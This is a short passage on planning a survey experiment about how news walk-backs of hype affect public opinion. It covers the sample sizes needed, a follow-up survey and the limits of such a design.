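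The experiment would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Testing whether the walk-back matters more for one speaker than for another would take about twice as many people in each of four groups. The researcher should also question everyone again a few weeks later, because the effect of a single news story may fade quickly. Even a large experiment might underestimate the damage, because years of hype could have effects that no single story can reproduce.
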